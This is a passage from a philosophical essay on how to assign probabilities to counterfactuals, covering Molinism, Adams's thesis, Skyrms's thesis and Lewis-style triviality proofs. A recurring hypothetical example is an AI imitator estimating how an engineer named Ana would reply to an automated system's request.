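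Craig (1994), in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, replies that the argument equivocates between reasons and causes. Suppose a couple decide to have children because they believe that their children would come to love God. If the belief is true, its truth gives them a reason to have children, and the children couldn't love God without existing, but it doesn't follow that the truth of the belief explains the children's love. Craig has a point, and even if he didn't, the argument targets truths that God consults before creating anyone. Stefánsson's counterfacts don't rely on theology, so they needn't be truths of that kind. The case for giving "Ana would refuse" a probability of 0 therefore rests mainly on the older argument that nothing makes it true.

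The conditional reading can differ from the chance reading too. In *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals*, Bradley (2016) imagines a bubble in ostrich-farming futures and a canny investor, Jim, who rarely loses money. If we learn that Jim has invested in these futures, we should expect him to profit. But if he *were* to invest, he would probably lose money, because the bubble is likely to burst. The readings differ because learning that he has invested gives us evidence about the market, but his investing wouldn't improve the market.

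The same could happen at the dam. Suppose the AI system sends its request only to engineers whose past messages suggest that they will approve. Learning that it had asked Ana would then be a reason to lower one's credence that she refuses, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.1. But sending her the request wouldn't make her any more likely to approve. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek (2014) quotes, uses conditional probability for both kinds of "if". She avoids this problem by denying that the conditional probability used for a counterfactual normally represents one's current degree of belief.

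A determinist may object that Ana's chance of refusing could only be 0 or 1. This follows if chances are tendencies that the complete state of her brain leaves open, which is close to Robert Adams's view. Bradley instead treats chances as the best possible judgements of a reasoner who knows all the facts about physical tendencies and frequencies, but not how events turn out. He thinks physical limits impose a kind of uncertainty on everyone, even about deterministic coin tosses. On an account like this, a determinist could accept that Ana's chance of refusing would be 0.3.

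### The mayor and the butcher

Robert Adams admits that we sometimes seem to know exactly what a person would freely have done. One of Plantinga's examples is Curley Smith, a fictitious mayor of Boston who accepts a bribe of $35,000 to drop his opposition to a freeway. Plantinga thinks Smith clearly would still have accepted if the bribe had been $36,000, and Robert Adams agrees.

He explains this by pointing out that Smith did accept a bribe to drop his opposition, so the "then" part of the conditional is true. A larger bribe would not have prevented that or made it less likely. He thinks these two facts are enough to make the conditional true. The same explanation doesn't work for Saul, who never besieged Keilah.

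If this is right, an imitator sometimes has a single action to match, rather than a distribution. Suppose Ana refused a contractor's request at nine o'clock. Sending the same request a minute later wouldn't have made a refusal less likely, so it is true that she would still have refused. But she never answered a request like the one from the AI system, so no actual refusal makes it true that she would have refused that one.

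But the explanation may count too many counterfactuals as true. Suppose someone tosses a coin with their left hand and it lands heads. Using their right hand wouldn't have prevented heads or made it less likely, so by the same test the coin would still have landed heads. That seems wrong, because it would have been a different toss, which could have gone either way. Smith's response to a larger bribe might likewise have been a new decision. We are probably so sure he would have taken it because he is greedy. If so, his case looks more like the butcher's, which Robert Adams finds more perplexing.

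Nobody asked the butcher for a pound of ground beef, and he didn't sell one. Yet we would normally say that he would certainly have sold it if a customer had asked and he had it in stock. It fits his habits and character, and he had no motive to refuse. Robert Adams considers three things one might say:

- The butcher would only probably have sold the meat, though we normally ignore the minute but real chance of a refusal.
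- He would certainly have sold it, because his character and dispositions would have causally determined him to.
- His character and dispositions make the sale absolutely certain without causally determining it.

Robert Adams rejects the idea of certainty without causation because he can't see what it would mean to make the sale certain without causing it. He isn't fully satisfied with either of the other two answers. If the butcher would only probably have sold the meat, we are wrong about a very ordinary case. If the butcher's character would have determined the sale, then selling meat isn't a free action in Robert Adams's sense, and it becomes harder to say which actions are.

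Hájek would say that the butcher would only probably have sold the meat, since he counts "would" as false whenever there is any chance of another outcome. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, offers an answer that Robert Adams doesn't consider, which is that a counterfactual can be true despite some exceptions if they are not too widespread. "The butcher would have sold the meat" can then be true even though he might have refused. Anyone who accepts this theory has to explain where Hájek's argument about the 100 million coin tosses goes wrong. The theory also does little to help with Ana's reply to the AI system, because 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are all far too low for a counterfactual to be true.

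The choice does matter for things Ana is very unlikely to do. If it's true only that the butcher would probably have sold the meat, then it's also true only that Ana would almost certainly have kept her password to herself. Suppose the chance that she would send it to the system is one in a million. An imitator that samples from her chances will, on average, give the password away once in a million such requests. On Leitgeb's theory, it can be simply true that she wouldn't send it, and an employer could rule out that reply for that reason.

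### Facts about the imagined circumstances

The chance reading still relies on some counterfactual facts. Robert Adams's reply to Suárez depends on things that would definitely have been true if David had stayed in Keilah. This is easy to accept in Saul's case, because he would still have had his army and his intention to capture David if David had stayed a few more days.

The men of Keilah are a harder case because their circumstances would have depended on Saul's choices. Suppose they would have had a 0.9 chance of surrendering David if Saul had offered them mercy, and a 0.4 chance if he had only threatened them. If Saul would have chosen freely between the two, then by Robert Adams's own argument there is no fact about which he would have done, so we can't say that their chance would have been 0.9 or that it would have been 0.4. One possible repair is to take their chance before Saul chooses,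 averaging over what he might do. If he was equally likely to do either, their chance would have been 0.65.

This view works only if the imagined situation fixes the chances of whatever it leaves open. In *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter discusses Einstein's daydream that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. The antecedent rules out Einstein's actual profession without specifying another. He might have been a barber, an electrician or unemployed, and it is unclear what would make it true that he would probably be a musician.

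Ana's case has a milder version of the problem. Suppose her chance of refusing would be 0.2 if she had been awake for eleven hours and 0.5 if she had been awake for thirteen, and that worlds of both kinds are equally close to ours. On Lewis's rule, a claim about what would have been the case is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds, so it is false that her chance of refusing would be 0.2, or any other exact value. It may still be true that her chance would be somewhere from 0.2 to 0.5, but the imitator needs an exact probability to draw a reply.

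## Conditional probability as the measure of a conditional

Robert Adams put the probability inside the counterfactual, as in "If the system had asked Ana, it would have been probable that she would refuse." Ernest Adams, a different philosopher, used probability to measure the whole conditional. He began with conditionals about how things are or will be, then extended his account to counterfactuals.

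### Red cards and diamonds

Someone draws a card from a standard pack and lays it face down. How confident should we be that if the card is red, it is a diamond? Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, uses this example, and the answer is easy to work out. The pack has 52 cards, of which 26 are red and 13 are diamonds, so

$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{P(\text{red and diamond})}{P(\text{red})} = \frac{13/52}{26/52} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

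"If the card is red, it is a diamond" is an indicative conditional, the kind people normally use when they haven't ruled out the antecedent. Adams's thesis is that the probability of an indicative "if A, B" is the conditional probability of B given A.

Standard logic textbooks treat "if A, B" as true whenever A is false or B is true, which can give a conditional a very different probability from the conditional probability of B given A. Suppose a card is drawn at random from a standard deck, and consider "If the card is the ace of spades, it is red". By the textbook rule, this is true of all 51 other cards, so its probability is 51/52, or about 98%. Nobody who knows that the ace of spades is black would be 98% confident of it. The conditional probability is 0, as it should be. Ernest Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, warned that using textbook logic for conditionals leads to fallacies.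 He proposed judging inferences by when their statements are justified rather than when they are true. In his 1975 book of the same title, he took the view that indicative conditionals have probabilities but no truth values.

The probability of a conditional "if A, B" measures how acceptable it is, meaning how confident we should be of B once we suppose A, so a conditional can have a probability even though it can't be true. Dorothy Edgington, in her 2008 address *Counterfactuals*, compares "if" with "most" in "most As are Bs". The claim that half of the red cards are diamonds is about the red cards only, and we can't in general restate such claims as claims about what proportion of the *whole pack* has some property. "If the card is red" likewise restricts which possibilities we count.

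Philosophers have objected more to the claim that conditionals lack truth values than to the claim that their probabilities are conditional probabilities. David Lewis called the second claim well established in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, although he had proved a triviality result against explaining it by truth conditions. In *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals*, Zhao points to a few exceptions where the intuitively correct probability differs from the conditional probability, which suggests that some indicatives have a second reading.

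### When the card turns out to be black

Now someone turns the card over, and it is the ace of spades. It still seems right to give "If it had been red, it would have been a diamond" a probability of 1/2. But we now give "the card is red" a probability of 0, so the formula for conditional probability divides by zero.

Present credences can give the wrong result even when the conditional probability is defined. Suppose someone sees a blue bird and says that it isn't a canary, because if it were, it would be yellow. They might allow a tiny probability that it is a canary somebody has dyed blue, so their conditional probability for "yellow" given "canary" is defined. But it is close to 0, since they can see that the bird is blue. They are still very confident of the counterfactual, and they need to be, because it is their reason for thinking that the bird isn't a canary.

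Ernest Adams's solution was to use an earlier state of belief. His 1976 paper *Prior Probabilities and Counterfactual Conditionals* pairs the counterfactual "If Alice were here, Bill would be too" with a "corresponding indicative", "If Alice is here, Bill is too". He proposed that the probability of a counterfactual now is the probability that its corresponding indicative had, or might have had, on some earlier occasion, and he described counterfactuals as a kind of "epistemic past tense". Before anyone turned the card over, the probability of a diamond given a red card was 1/2. Before anyone saw the bird's colour, the probability that it was yellow given that it was a canary was close to 1.

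The proposal also explains a pair of sentences that many philosophers take to show that "if" works differently in counterfactuals:

- If Oswald wasn't Kennedy's killer, somebody else was.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, somebody else would have.

We know that somebody killed Kennedy, so we accept the indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." But we can also think that, before the shooting, it was very unlikely that anyone else would kill him if Oswald didn't. As Edgington points out, these judgements don't conflict, because they are based on conditional probabilities at different times.

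The earlier occasion need not be real. None of Ana's colleagues ever wondered whether she would refuse to let an AI system run the gates, so there is no earlier credence to look up. We would have to ask what someone would have thought just before the request if the question had come up, and that depends on who that person is and how much they know about her.

### Two buttons and a light

An earlier credence may also have been mistaken. In one of Edgington's examples, someone warns, "If you touch that wire you will get a shock." The listener doesn't touch it, and a circuit tester then shows that the power is off. However confident the speaker was, we should now say that the listener would *not* have got a shock.

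Ernest Adams raised a harder puzzle for his own proposal, in which nobody makes a mistake beforehand. His example is a box with two buttons and a light. The light comes on if someone has pushed exactly one of the buttons, and stays off if someone has pushed both or nobody has pushed either. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that someone has pushed button A and, independently, a one in a million chance that someone has pushed button B. We come into the room without knowing what has happened. If someone has pushed B, the light will come on unless someone has pushed A as well, so

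$$P(\text{light} \mid B) = 0.999.$$

To our surprise, the light comes on. Someone must have pushed exactly one button, and it was almost certainly A:

$$P(A \text{ only} \mid \text{light}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.999999}{0.001 \times 0.999999 + 0.000001 \times 0.999} \approx 0.999.$$

If someone had pushed B, both buttons would almost certainly have been down and the light would have stayed off. So we should give "if someone had pushed B, the light would have come on" a credence of about 0.001. The prior conditional probability was 0.999, and the present one is 1 because we can see that the light is on, so both are far too high.

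Ernest Adams conceded in 1975 that his hypothesis about counterfactuals was untenable, or at best dubious, as a fully general claim, but he still thought it explained too much to ignore. Edgington (2014), in *Estimating Conditional Chances and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, tries to solve the puzzle in a way consistent with Adams's approach.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms responded by replacing the earlier credence with an earlier chance. We may not know what that chance was, so we use everything we know *now* to judge what it was *then*. Take the moment when it was already settled whether anyone had pushed A, but someone could still have pushed B. If someone had pushed A, the chance of the light coming on given B was 0, and otherwise it was 1. Having seen the light, we give these possibilities credences of about 0.999 and 0.001, so the expected chance is

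$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.001,$$

which is the answer we wanted.

### Averaging over chances

Skyrms proposed the general principle in 1980 and 1981, according to Bradley, who calls it Skyrms's thesis. Let $\text{Ch}_t(B \mid A)$ be the chance of $B$ given $A$ at a suitable earlier time $t$. Then

$$P(A > B) = \sum_x x \cdot P\big(\text{Ch}_t(B \mid A) = x\big).$$

This is a weighted average like the one in Lewis's coin example, but of conditional chances at the earlier time. Skyrms wrote of "propensities", but later philosophers usually state the thesis in terms of chance.

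Schultheis illustrates it with a coin that nobody tossed at noon. If we know that the coin was fair, our credence that it would have landed heads should be 0.5. Now suppose we are unsure about the coin, and give equal credence to its having had a 0.3 chance of heads and a 0.6 chance. Then our credence should be

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.45.$$

Bradley's reason for averaging in this way is that we should treat chance as an expert. Suppose we trust a weather forecaster completely but missed today's forecast, and think she is equally likely to have given rain a 30% or a 60% chance. We should then be 45% confident that it will rain, even though we are sure she didn't say 45%.

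The same calculation works for Ana. Her colleague Dan agrees with Ben that her reply is open, but isn't sure what the chances of each reply are. A report about an automated gate that failed at another dam has been going round. Dan thinks Ana would be more likely to refuse if she has read it, and his credence that she has is 0.5.

| Reply | Ana's chance if she hasn't read the report | Ana's chance if she has | Dan's credence |
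|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Ask for more information | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Dan's 0.45 for a refusal is a credence. Averaging Ana's two possible chances, 0.3 and 0.6, is the sensible way to deal with his ignorance, but Dan knows the result matches neither. If he finds the report on her desk with her notes in the margin, he should move to 0.6, although nothing about Ana has changed. An imitator that samples from Dan's column would refuse one and a half times as often as it should if her chance is 0.3, and three quarters as often as it should if her chance is 0.6.

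The request itself can also be evidence about Ana, as in the earlier case where the system asked only engineers who seemed likely to approve. Suppose it is four times as likely to approach engineers who haven't read the report. Given that it asks Ana, Dan should be 80% confident that she hasn't read it, so his conditional probability for a refusal is

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.36.$$

Skyrms's thesis still gives 0.45, because the request wouldn't have changed what she had read. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, notes that the two numbers can differ when we aren't certain about the chances. The difference disappears once the imitator receives a request that the system chose to send to Ana. That request is evidence that she is the sort of engineer the system approaches, so the imitator's credences about the report should be 0.8 and 0.2, and Skyrms's formula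 also gives 0.36.

### From "will" to "would"

Edgington thinks Ernest Adams was right to treat indicatives and counterfactuals alike, and that neither kind has truth values. She acknowledges that this view of counterfactuals is very unpopular. Most philosophers who accept Adams's account of indicatives use something like Lewis's closest worlds for counterfactuals.

She argues that this combination fails when "will" changes to "would". Fred asks his doctor whether an operation will cure him, and the doctor says she is about 90% sure that it will. Fred decides against it, and the doctor, with no new information, says it is very likely that he would have been cured if he had had the operation. It seems obvious that the doctor has kept the same opinion and only changed the tense. But on Lewis's theory, "he would have been cured" is true only if the operation succeeds in all the closest worlds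 where he has it, and the doctor is sure that it fails in some of them. She would have to go from 90% confident that the operation will cure Fred to certain that the counterfactual is false, just because he said no.

Robert Adams has a way out, because he can say that if Fred had had the operation, his chance of a cure would have been 0.9. Edgington replies that the doctor needn't believe this of every way the operation might have gone. Suppose nine operations in ten are routine and have a 0.98 chance of success, while one in ten runs into complications and has a 0.18 chance. The average is

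$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.9,$$

although neither kind of operation has a 0.9 chance. Someone on Robert Adams's side can take the chance before the operation begins, as with the men of Keilah, which works if the complications are a matter of chance. It doesn't help if the antecedent also leaves open which of two surgeons would have operated, and there was never any chance process for choosing between them. Edgington's other reply is that it sounds contradictory to say that Fred certainly wouldn't have been cured but that it is 90% likely he would have been. That carries less weight, since philosophers who separate the two readings already expect ordinary speakers to run them together.

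Leitgeb keeps truth values by counting a counterfactual as true when the conditional chance is very high. Edgington raises several objections to such proposals. Suppose the threshold is 99%. If we know that the chance of B given A was exactly 99%, then on this view we should be certain that B would have happened, though we are only 99% sure. If the chance was 90%, we should reject the counterfactual, though we think it is 90% likely. A threshold also turns both Ana's 0.3 and her 0.1 into "false", so an imitator that needs to tell them apart has to use the chances themselves.

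Edgington also doubts that these probabilities describe any hidden fact. Suppose that 90% of the red balls in a bag have black spots, and that she didn't pick a ball. It was 90% likely that she would have got one with a spot if she had picked a red ball. She asks whether even God could know that it is *true* that she would have got one with a spot. Molina would have said yes. Edgington's theory doesn't need such a truth, because the 90% comes from the proportion of red balls in the bag that have spots.

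### Hájek's objections

Like Edgington, Alan Hájek rejects similarity theories such as Stalnaker's and Lewis's, but he thinks her alternative fails too. In *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (2014), he argues that the numbers she uses may not be probabilities.

One of Hájek's objections is that Edgington's probabilities for counterfactuals don't guide how much people should pay for bets, as credences normally do. Suppose nobody threw a certain fair die at noon. Edgington would give 5/6 to "if someone had thrown it at noon, it would have landed higher than 1". But a $1 bet on that outcome, conditional on a throw, is worth nothing now, because nobody threw the die and the bet is called off. Edgington can reply that 5/6 of a dollar would have been the right price before noon. Hájek answers that this guides an imaginary earlier person, not the one who has the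 credence now, though he doesn't claim that this settles the matter.

An imitator is in a better position than Hájek's bettor because it has to act on the probability it assigns, even if no bet on the counterfactual could ever pay out. If it gives 0.45 to "Ana would refuse", it refuses in 45% of its draws.

His objection about accuracy is harder to answer. A common way to score a credence is to measure its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If a counterfactual has no truth value, there is no such distance to measure. Ana's employer can score the imitator on requests that she answered, but on this view there is no hidden correct reply to the AI system's request to score it against. 0.45 could still be better than 0.6 because of a fact about her chances, or because the evidence supports it better.

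Hájek also asks how Edgington's numbers can satisfy the rule that the probabilities of incompatible statements add up. Statements are incompatible if they can't all be true, which makes little sense for statements that are never true. He grants that the problem is milder when several conditionals share an antecedent. If we suppose that the system asks Ana, "she refuses" and "she approves" are ordinary incompatible statements, so her three probabilities can add up to 1. He doesn't see how to extend this to conditionals with different antecedents, such as one about what she would say to the AI system and one about what she would say to a contractor.

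Hájek also worries that the theory is too subjective. Edgington describes the probability of a counterfactual as "your view about how likely it was" that B would have happened, given A. Hájek points out that scientists use counterfactuals that have nothing to do with anybody's view. If we drop "your view" and keep "how likely it was", we get the conditional chance, which is objective. In Ana's case, the probability of a refusal is then either 0.3 or 0.6, and Dan's 0.45 is only his estimate.

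### When to take the chance

Changing the time $t$ in the formula can completely change the answer. In the example of the two buttons, we took the chance after it was settled whether anyone had pushed A. If we instead take it before anyone could have pushed either button, the chance of the light given B is 0.999 whatever happened later, and Skyrms's thesis gives the same wrong answer as Ernest Adams's earlier proposal.

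Schwarz suggests taking the chance shortly before the time that the antecedent is about. This usually works. Suppose the AI system contacts Ana's imitator at midnight. At noon, a levee upstream had a 0.9 chance of holding, and Ana's chance of refusing would be 0.2 if it held and 0.7 if it failed. At noon, the chance that she would refuse a request at midnight was therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.25.$$

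The levee failed at ten o'clock, so by 11:59 the chance was 0.7. The imitator should use 0.7 because the flood had already got worse by the time Ana would have answered.

But sometimes even the last moment before the antecedent is too early. Edgington imagines that her car breaks down on the way to the airport and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught the plane, she would be halfway to Paris by now. The mechanic, who has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that she would be dead. Suppose a rare chance event caused the crash, and her being on board would have made no difference to it. The mechanic seems to be right, even though, when she could still have caught the plane, the chance that she would die if she did was tiny.

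Edgington therefore amends the rule. We take the chance at a time when the antecedent could still have come true, but we also count later facts that bear on the outcome, as long as they are causally independent of the antecedent. Once we include the crash, which is such a fact, the traveler's probability of dying if she had caught the plane rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

Hájek thinks this is close but not quite right. Suppose the plane crashed because it had too many people on board. Edgington would have made it slightly heavier, so the crash isn't causally independent of whether she caught the plane. By her rule we can't take the crash into account, but it seems even clearer that the plane would have crashed with her on it. Perhaps the rule should also let us keep facts that the antecedent would have made more likely, though nobody could apply that rule without already knowing a good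 deal about what would have caused what.

An imitator and an inquiry could justifiably give different probabilities for the same reply. Suppose the mayor phones the control room at one minute past midnight and begs the staff not to hand over the gates, and that he would have phoned whether or not Ana was there. She takes several minutes to answer an unusual request, so she would probably have heard the call before replying. An inquiry a month later can take the call into account and conclude that she would very probably have refused. The imitator replied at midnight and couldn't have known about the call, so its 0.7 was still the best number to act on.

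### A number for every reply

Skyrms's thesis gives an imitator something it can use. Let $s$ be the situation and $a$ a possible reply. If Ana has chances, the imitator can estimate them and average over what it doesn't know. But Hájek points out that free actions may not have chances at all, and then the formula has nothing to average. Schwarz describes a way to extend it. We divide the possibilities into hypotheses $K_1, K_2, \ldots$ about the relevant background facts, and where the chances run out, we use our own conditional credences within each hypothesis:

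$$P(s > a) = \sum_i P(K_i)\, P(a \mid s \text{ and } K_i).$$

For Dan, the hypotheses are that Ana has read the report and that she hasn't. He can follow the same steps even if he thinks 0.3 and 0.6 are only reasonable degrees of confidence, not chances. But the result then depends on his judgement as well as on Ana.

Either way, he gets probabilities of 0.1 for approving, 0.45 for refusing and 0.45 for asking for more information. An imitator can sample its reply using those probabilities, and its designers don't have to claim that any of the three is the reply Ana would have given.

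## Why the probability of a conditional cannot always be a conditional probability

Suppose "if the system asked Ana, she would refuse" expresses a proposition, something that is either true or false, and suppose its probability of being true always equals the conditional probability that Ana refuses given that the system asks her. The designers could then say that the imitator's distribution measures how likely each reply is to be the one Ana would give, and nobody would have to choose between a single answer and a set of probabilities.

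Bradley's *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals* credits Robert Stalnaker with the first attempt to build such a theory, for indicative conditionals. David Lewis suggested that conditional probabilities could be probabilities of conditionals in an abandoned textbook manuscript from 1969, which Schwarz discusses. But in 1976 Lewis proved that this can't be true in general.

### Lewis's proof with a pack of cards

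Lewis assumes that rational credences obey the laws of probability and stay rational when someone learns a fact and conditionalises on it, replacing each credence with the credence conditional on that fact. As he puts the result in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, no *uniform* interpretation of "if" makes the probability of a conditional equal the corresponding conditional probability, except in trivial cases.

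The card lying face down shows how the proof works. By Adams's thesis, "if the card is red, it is a diamond" has a probability of 1/2. Suppose someone peeks and tells us that the card is a diamond. Adams's thesis also applies to our new credences, in which the probability of a diamond given a red card is 1, so the conditional now has a probability of 1. If we learn instead that the card isn't a diamond, the same reasoning gives the conditional a probability of 0. A quarter of the cards are diamonds. If the conditional is a proposition, its probability before anyone peeks must therefore be

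$$1 \times \frac{1}{4} + 0 \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

That is the probability that the card is a diamond, whatever its colour, but the answer should have been 1/2. In general, $P(B \mid A) = P(B)$ whenever A leaves both B and not-B possible, so A could be evidence for B only if it settled whether B is true. Only degenerate sets of credences have this property, which is why philosophers call this a triviality result.

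Schultheis derives another consequence from Lewis's assumptions. Suppose we don't know whether Milo is at a picnic or what mood he is in, and then learn that if he is at a picnic, he is in a good mood. The assumptions imply that we should become certain he is in a good mood, even though he may not be at a picnic.

Giving up Adams's thesis doesn't avoid the problem, because a much weaker principle also leads to it. Bradley considers the rule that if we are certain B is false but think A may be true, we should give "if A, B" a probability of 0. For instance, someone who knows that the card isn't a diamond, but not whether it is red, should reject "if it is red, it is a diamond". If the conditional is a fixed set of possible worlds, it satisfies this rule for every set of credences only if the card is a diamond in all of those worlds. The conditional's probability then can't exceed 1/4.

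### The same problem with chances

Lewis's proof concerns indicative conditionals. Schultheis gives a parallel proof against Skyrms's thesis, stated for any antecedent and consequent. Ana's colleague Dan can serve as an example. By Skyrms's thesis, his credence that Ana would have refused is 0.45, the average of the two chances he thinks equally likely, 0.3 and 0.6.

Let $R$ be "if the system had asked Ana, she would have refused" and $E$ be "Ana's chance of refusing, given the request, was 1". Suppose $R$ is a proposition and Dan gives some credence to both $R$ and its negation.

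- (a) If $P(R) = 1$, then $P(E) = 1$. By Skyrms's thesis, $P(R)$ is an average of the possible chances. No chance is above 1, so the average is 1 only if all of Dan's credence is on a chance of 1.
- (b) If $P(R) = 0$, then $P(E) = 0$. An average of 0 puts all of his credence on a chance of 0.
- (c) $P(E \mid R) = 1$. If Dan conditionalised on $R$, he would be certain of it, and his new credences would also be rational, so (a) would apply to them.
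- (d) $P(E \mid \neg R) = 0$. This follows from (b) in the same way.
- (e) $P(E) = P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R)$, by the law of total probability.
- (f) $P(E) = P(R)$, which we get by putting the 1 from (c) and the 0 from (d) into (e).
- (g) $P(E) = \sum_x x \cdot P(\text{Ch} = x)$, because Skyrms's thesis says that $P(R)$ equals this sum.

The sum in (g) already includes $1 \times P(E)$, the contribution from a chance of 1. Every other term must therefore be zero, so Dan can't give any credence to a chance strictly between 0 and 1.

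By line (f), he should have a credence of 0.45 that Ana's chance of refusing was 1. But he is certain that it was either 0.3 or 0.6, so his credence that it was 1 is 0.

The proof doesn't affect Carla, who thinks Ana's reply was fixed in advance. She gives a probability of 0.3 both to "Ana would have refused" and to the chance of a refusal having been 1, as line (f) requires. The proof is a problem for Ben, who thinks the reply was open and the chance of a refusal was exactly 0.3.

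Leitgeb's own proof makes the source of the trouble easier to see. If Dan learned exactly which possible world was actual, and Ana's chance of refusing in that world was 0.3, then under Skyrms's thesis he should give $R$ a credence of 0.3. But if $R$ is an ordinary proposition, it is either true or false in that world, so Dan should give it a credence of 1 or 0.

### Conditionals without propositions

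Edgington's solution is to deny that $R$ is a proposition. In *Probabilities of conditionals*, Ciardelli and Ommundsen defend this view for a large class of indicative conditionals and use a fair die to show where the proofs fail.

Someone has rolled the die, and nobody has seen the result. Call 1, 2 and 3 "low". "If the number is low, it is a two" has a probability of 1/3. If we learn that the number is even, the probability rises to 1, since 2 is the only low even number. If we learn that it is odd, the probability falls to 0. Even and odd are equally likely, so the law of total probability gives

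$$1 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0 \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

which isn't 1/3. Ciardelli and Ommundsen think all three judgements about the die are correct. They conclude that the law of total probability, which holds for propositions, doesn't hold for these conditionals.

On their account, as on Edgington's, the antecedent restricts which outcomes we count, and this explains why the calculation goes wrong. Two of the three low numbers are odd, so once we suppose that the number is low, "even" should have a weight of 1/3 and "odd" a weight of 2/3. The average is then $1 \times 1/3 + 0 \times 2/3 = 1/3$, the correct value. Anyone who extends this view to counterfactuals, as Edgington does, can reject line (e) of Schultheis's proof for the same reason.

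People treat conditionals as claims about how things are, which is a problem for the view that conditionals are neither true nor false. Bradley points out that we argue over them much as we argue over facts, and draw factual conclusions from them. Anyone told "the system asked Ana" and "if it asked her, she refused" would infer that she refused. It is hard to see how that inference works if the second sentence isn't true or false.

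Negation is also awkward. A witness at the inquiry might say, "It is not the case that Ana would have refused." If there is no proposition to deny, perhaps the witness means that if the system had asked, she would *not* have refused. Leitgeb argues that this way of reading negations leads to mistakes. If a match has an even chance of lighting when struck, it is not the case that if someone struck it, it would be very likely to light. Moving the "not" to the end in the same way gives "if someone struck it, it would be very likely not to light", which is false. Bradley reports that Edgington and Allan Gibbard, another philosopher who denies that conditionals state facts, aren't much troubled by objections about compound sentences, because they doubt that rival theories handle them well either.

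### A proposition that depends on what people know

Pruss (2019), in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, shows a limit to the triviality results by proving that any set of probabilities can be extended to include a new conditional that satisfies Adams's thesis and several other axioms for conditionals. So the thesis can hold for one person's credences at one time. Problems arise when the credences change and the conditional is supposed to keep its meaning.

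Schultheis therefore lets the proposition a conditional expresses depend on a body of information, which in simple cases is what the speaker knows. This view builds on work by Bas van Fraassen and Andrew Bacon. Gibbard's story about a poker game illustrates it. Pete must either call or fold. Zack has seen the opponent's hand and signalled it to Pete, so he later writes, "If Pete called, he won." Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is worse, so he writes, "If Pete called, he lost." Each seems to be right given what he knows.

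For counterfactuals, the relevant information is the part of our knowledge we hold fixed when we imagine that the antecedent is true. When Dan considers what Ana would have said, he holds fixed what he knows about her before the flood, but not the fact that the system never asked her. Schultheis replaces Skyrms's thesis with a principle that ties Dan's credence in *his* counterfactual to the chances given the information *he* holds fixed. This blocks line (c), because if Dan conditionalised on $R$, his information would change and he would express a different proposition by "she would have refused". The principle would apply to that new proposition, not to $R$, so it wouldn't follow that her chance of refusing was 1.

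Van Fraassen's models show how a proposition could have the right probability. Suppose there are three possible worlds. In $r$ the system asks Ana and she refuses, in $d$ it asks and she does something else, and in $n$ it never asks. In place of single worlds, we consider the six orders in which these worlds can come:

$$rdn,\quad rnd,\quad drn,\quad dnr,\quad nrd,\quad ndr.$$

The first world in each sequence gives the ordinary facts, and the rest gives the conditional facts. "If the system asks Ana, she refuses" is true in a sequence if $r$ comes before $d$. If the three worlds are equally likely, the conditional is true in three of the six sequences, so its probability is 1/2, which is also the probability of $r$ given that the system asks. Suppose we then learn that the system never asked. Only the sequences $nrd$ and $ndr$ are left, and the conditional is true in one of them, so its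 probability is still 1/2.

One drawback of this account is that people with different information often aren't discussing the same proposition. When Dan finds the report about the failed gate on Ana's desk and moves from 0.45 to 0.6, he would naturally say that he has learned more about the question he was already asking. But on Schultheis's account, his words now express a different proposition. She also offers no new theory of which information people hold fixed, though she suggests Edgington's rule about causal independence to anyone who wants one. Her proof that her principle is consistent covers only simplified models.

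### Truths that the ordinary facts leave open

Bradley keeps the proposition but changes what makes it true. He evaluates a conditional at a *pair* of worlds, the actual one and the one that would be actual if the antecedent were true. He calls the second the "counter-actual" world. Suppose the system never contacts Ana, and call the actual world $n$. Ben's view then looks like this:

| Actual world | Counter-actual world | Probability | "Ana would have refused" |
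|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | she approves | 0.1 | false |
| $n$ | she refuses | 0.3 | true |
| $n$ | she asks for more information | 0.6 | false |

The ordinary facts are the same in every row, so they don't settle whether she would have refused. But the claim is true in one row and false in the other two, and its probability is 0.3. Leitgeb's proof doesn't apply, because the claim isn't true or false in $n$ alone.

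Ben's probabilities come from Ana's chances, but Bradley doesn't think chances can determine the probabilities of conditionals in every world. If the system asked Ana and she refused, then "if it asked her, she would refuse" is true, even if her chance of refusing was only 0.3. Bradley therefore suggests that the probabilities of conditionals match the chances on average, across all worlds with the same chances. Suppose the system asks her in every one of a group of worlds where her chance of refusing is 0.3. The conditional is true where she refuses and false elsewhere, so if the probabilities of these worlds follow the chances, its average truth value is 0.3, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

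Bradley's pairs also cast doubt on line (a) of Schultheis's proof. If an oracle told Dan which row he was in, and in that row Ana would have refused, he would be certain of this but have no reason to think that her chance of refusing had been 1. The oracle is like Lewis's witness who saw the coin land. If Lewis's rule for chances makes an exception for such witnesses, Skyrms's thesis could make one for oracles. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, makes a related complaint about Lewis's proof, which he thinks depends on an implausibly strong idea of what it takes for a constraint on credences to be a requirement of rationality. He adds that Lewis later gave up that idea in other contexts.

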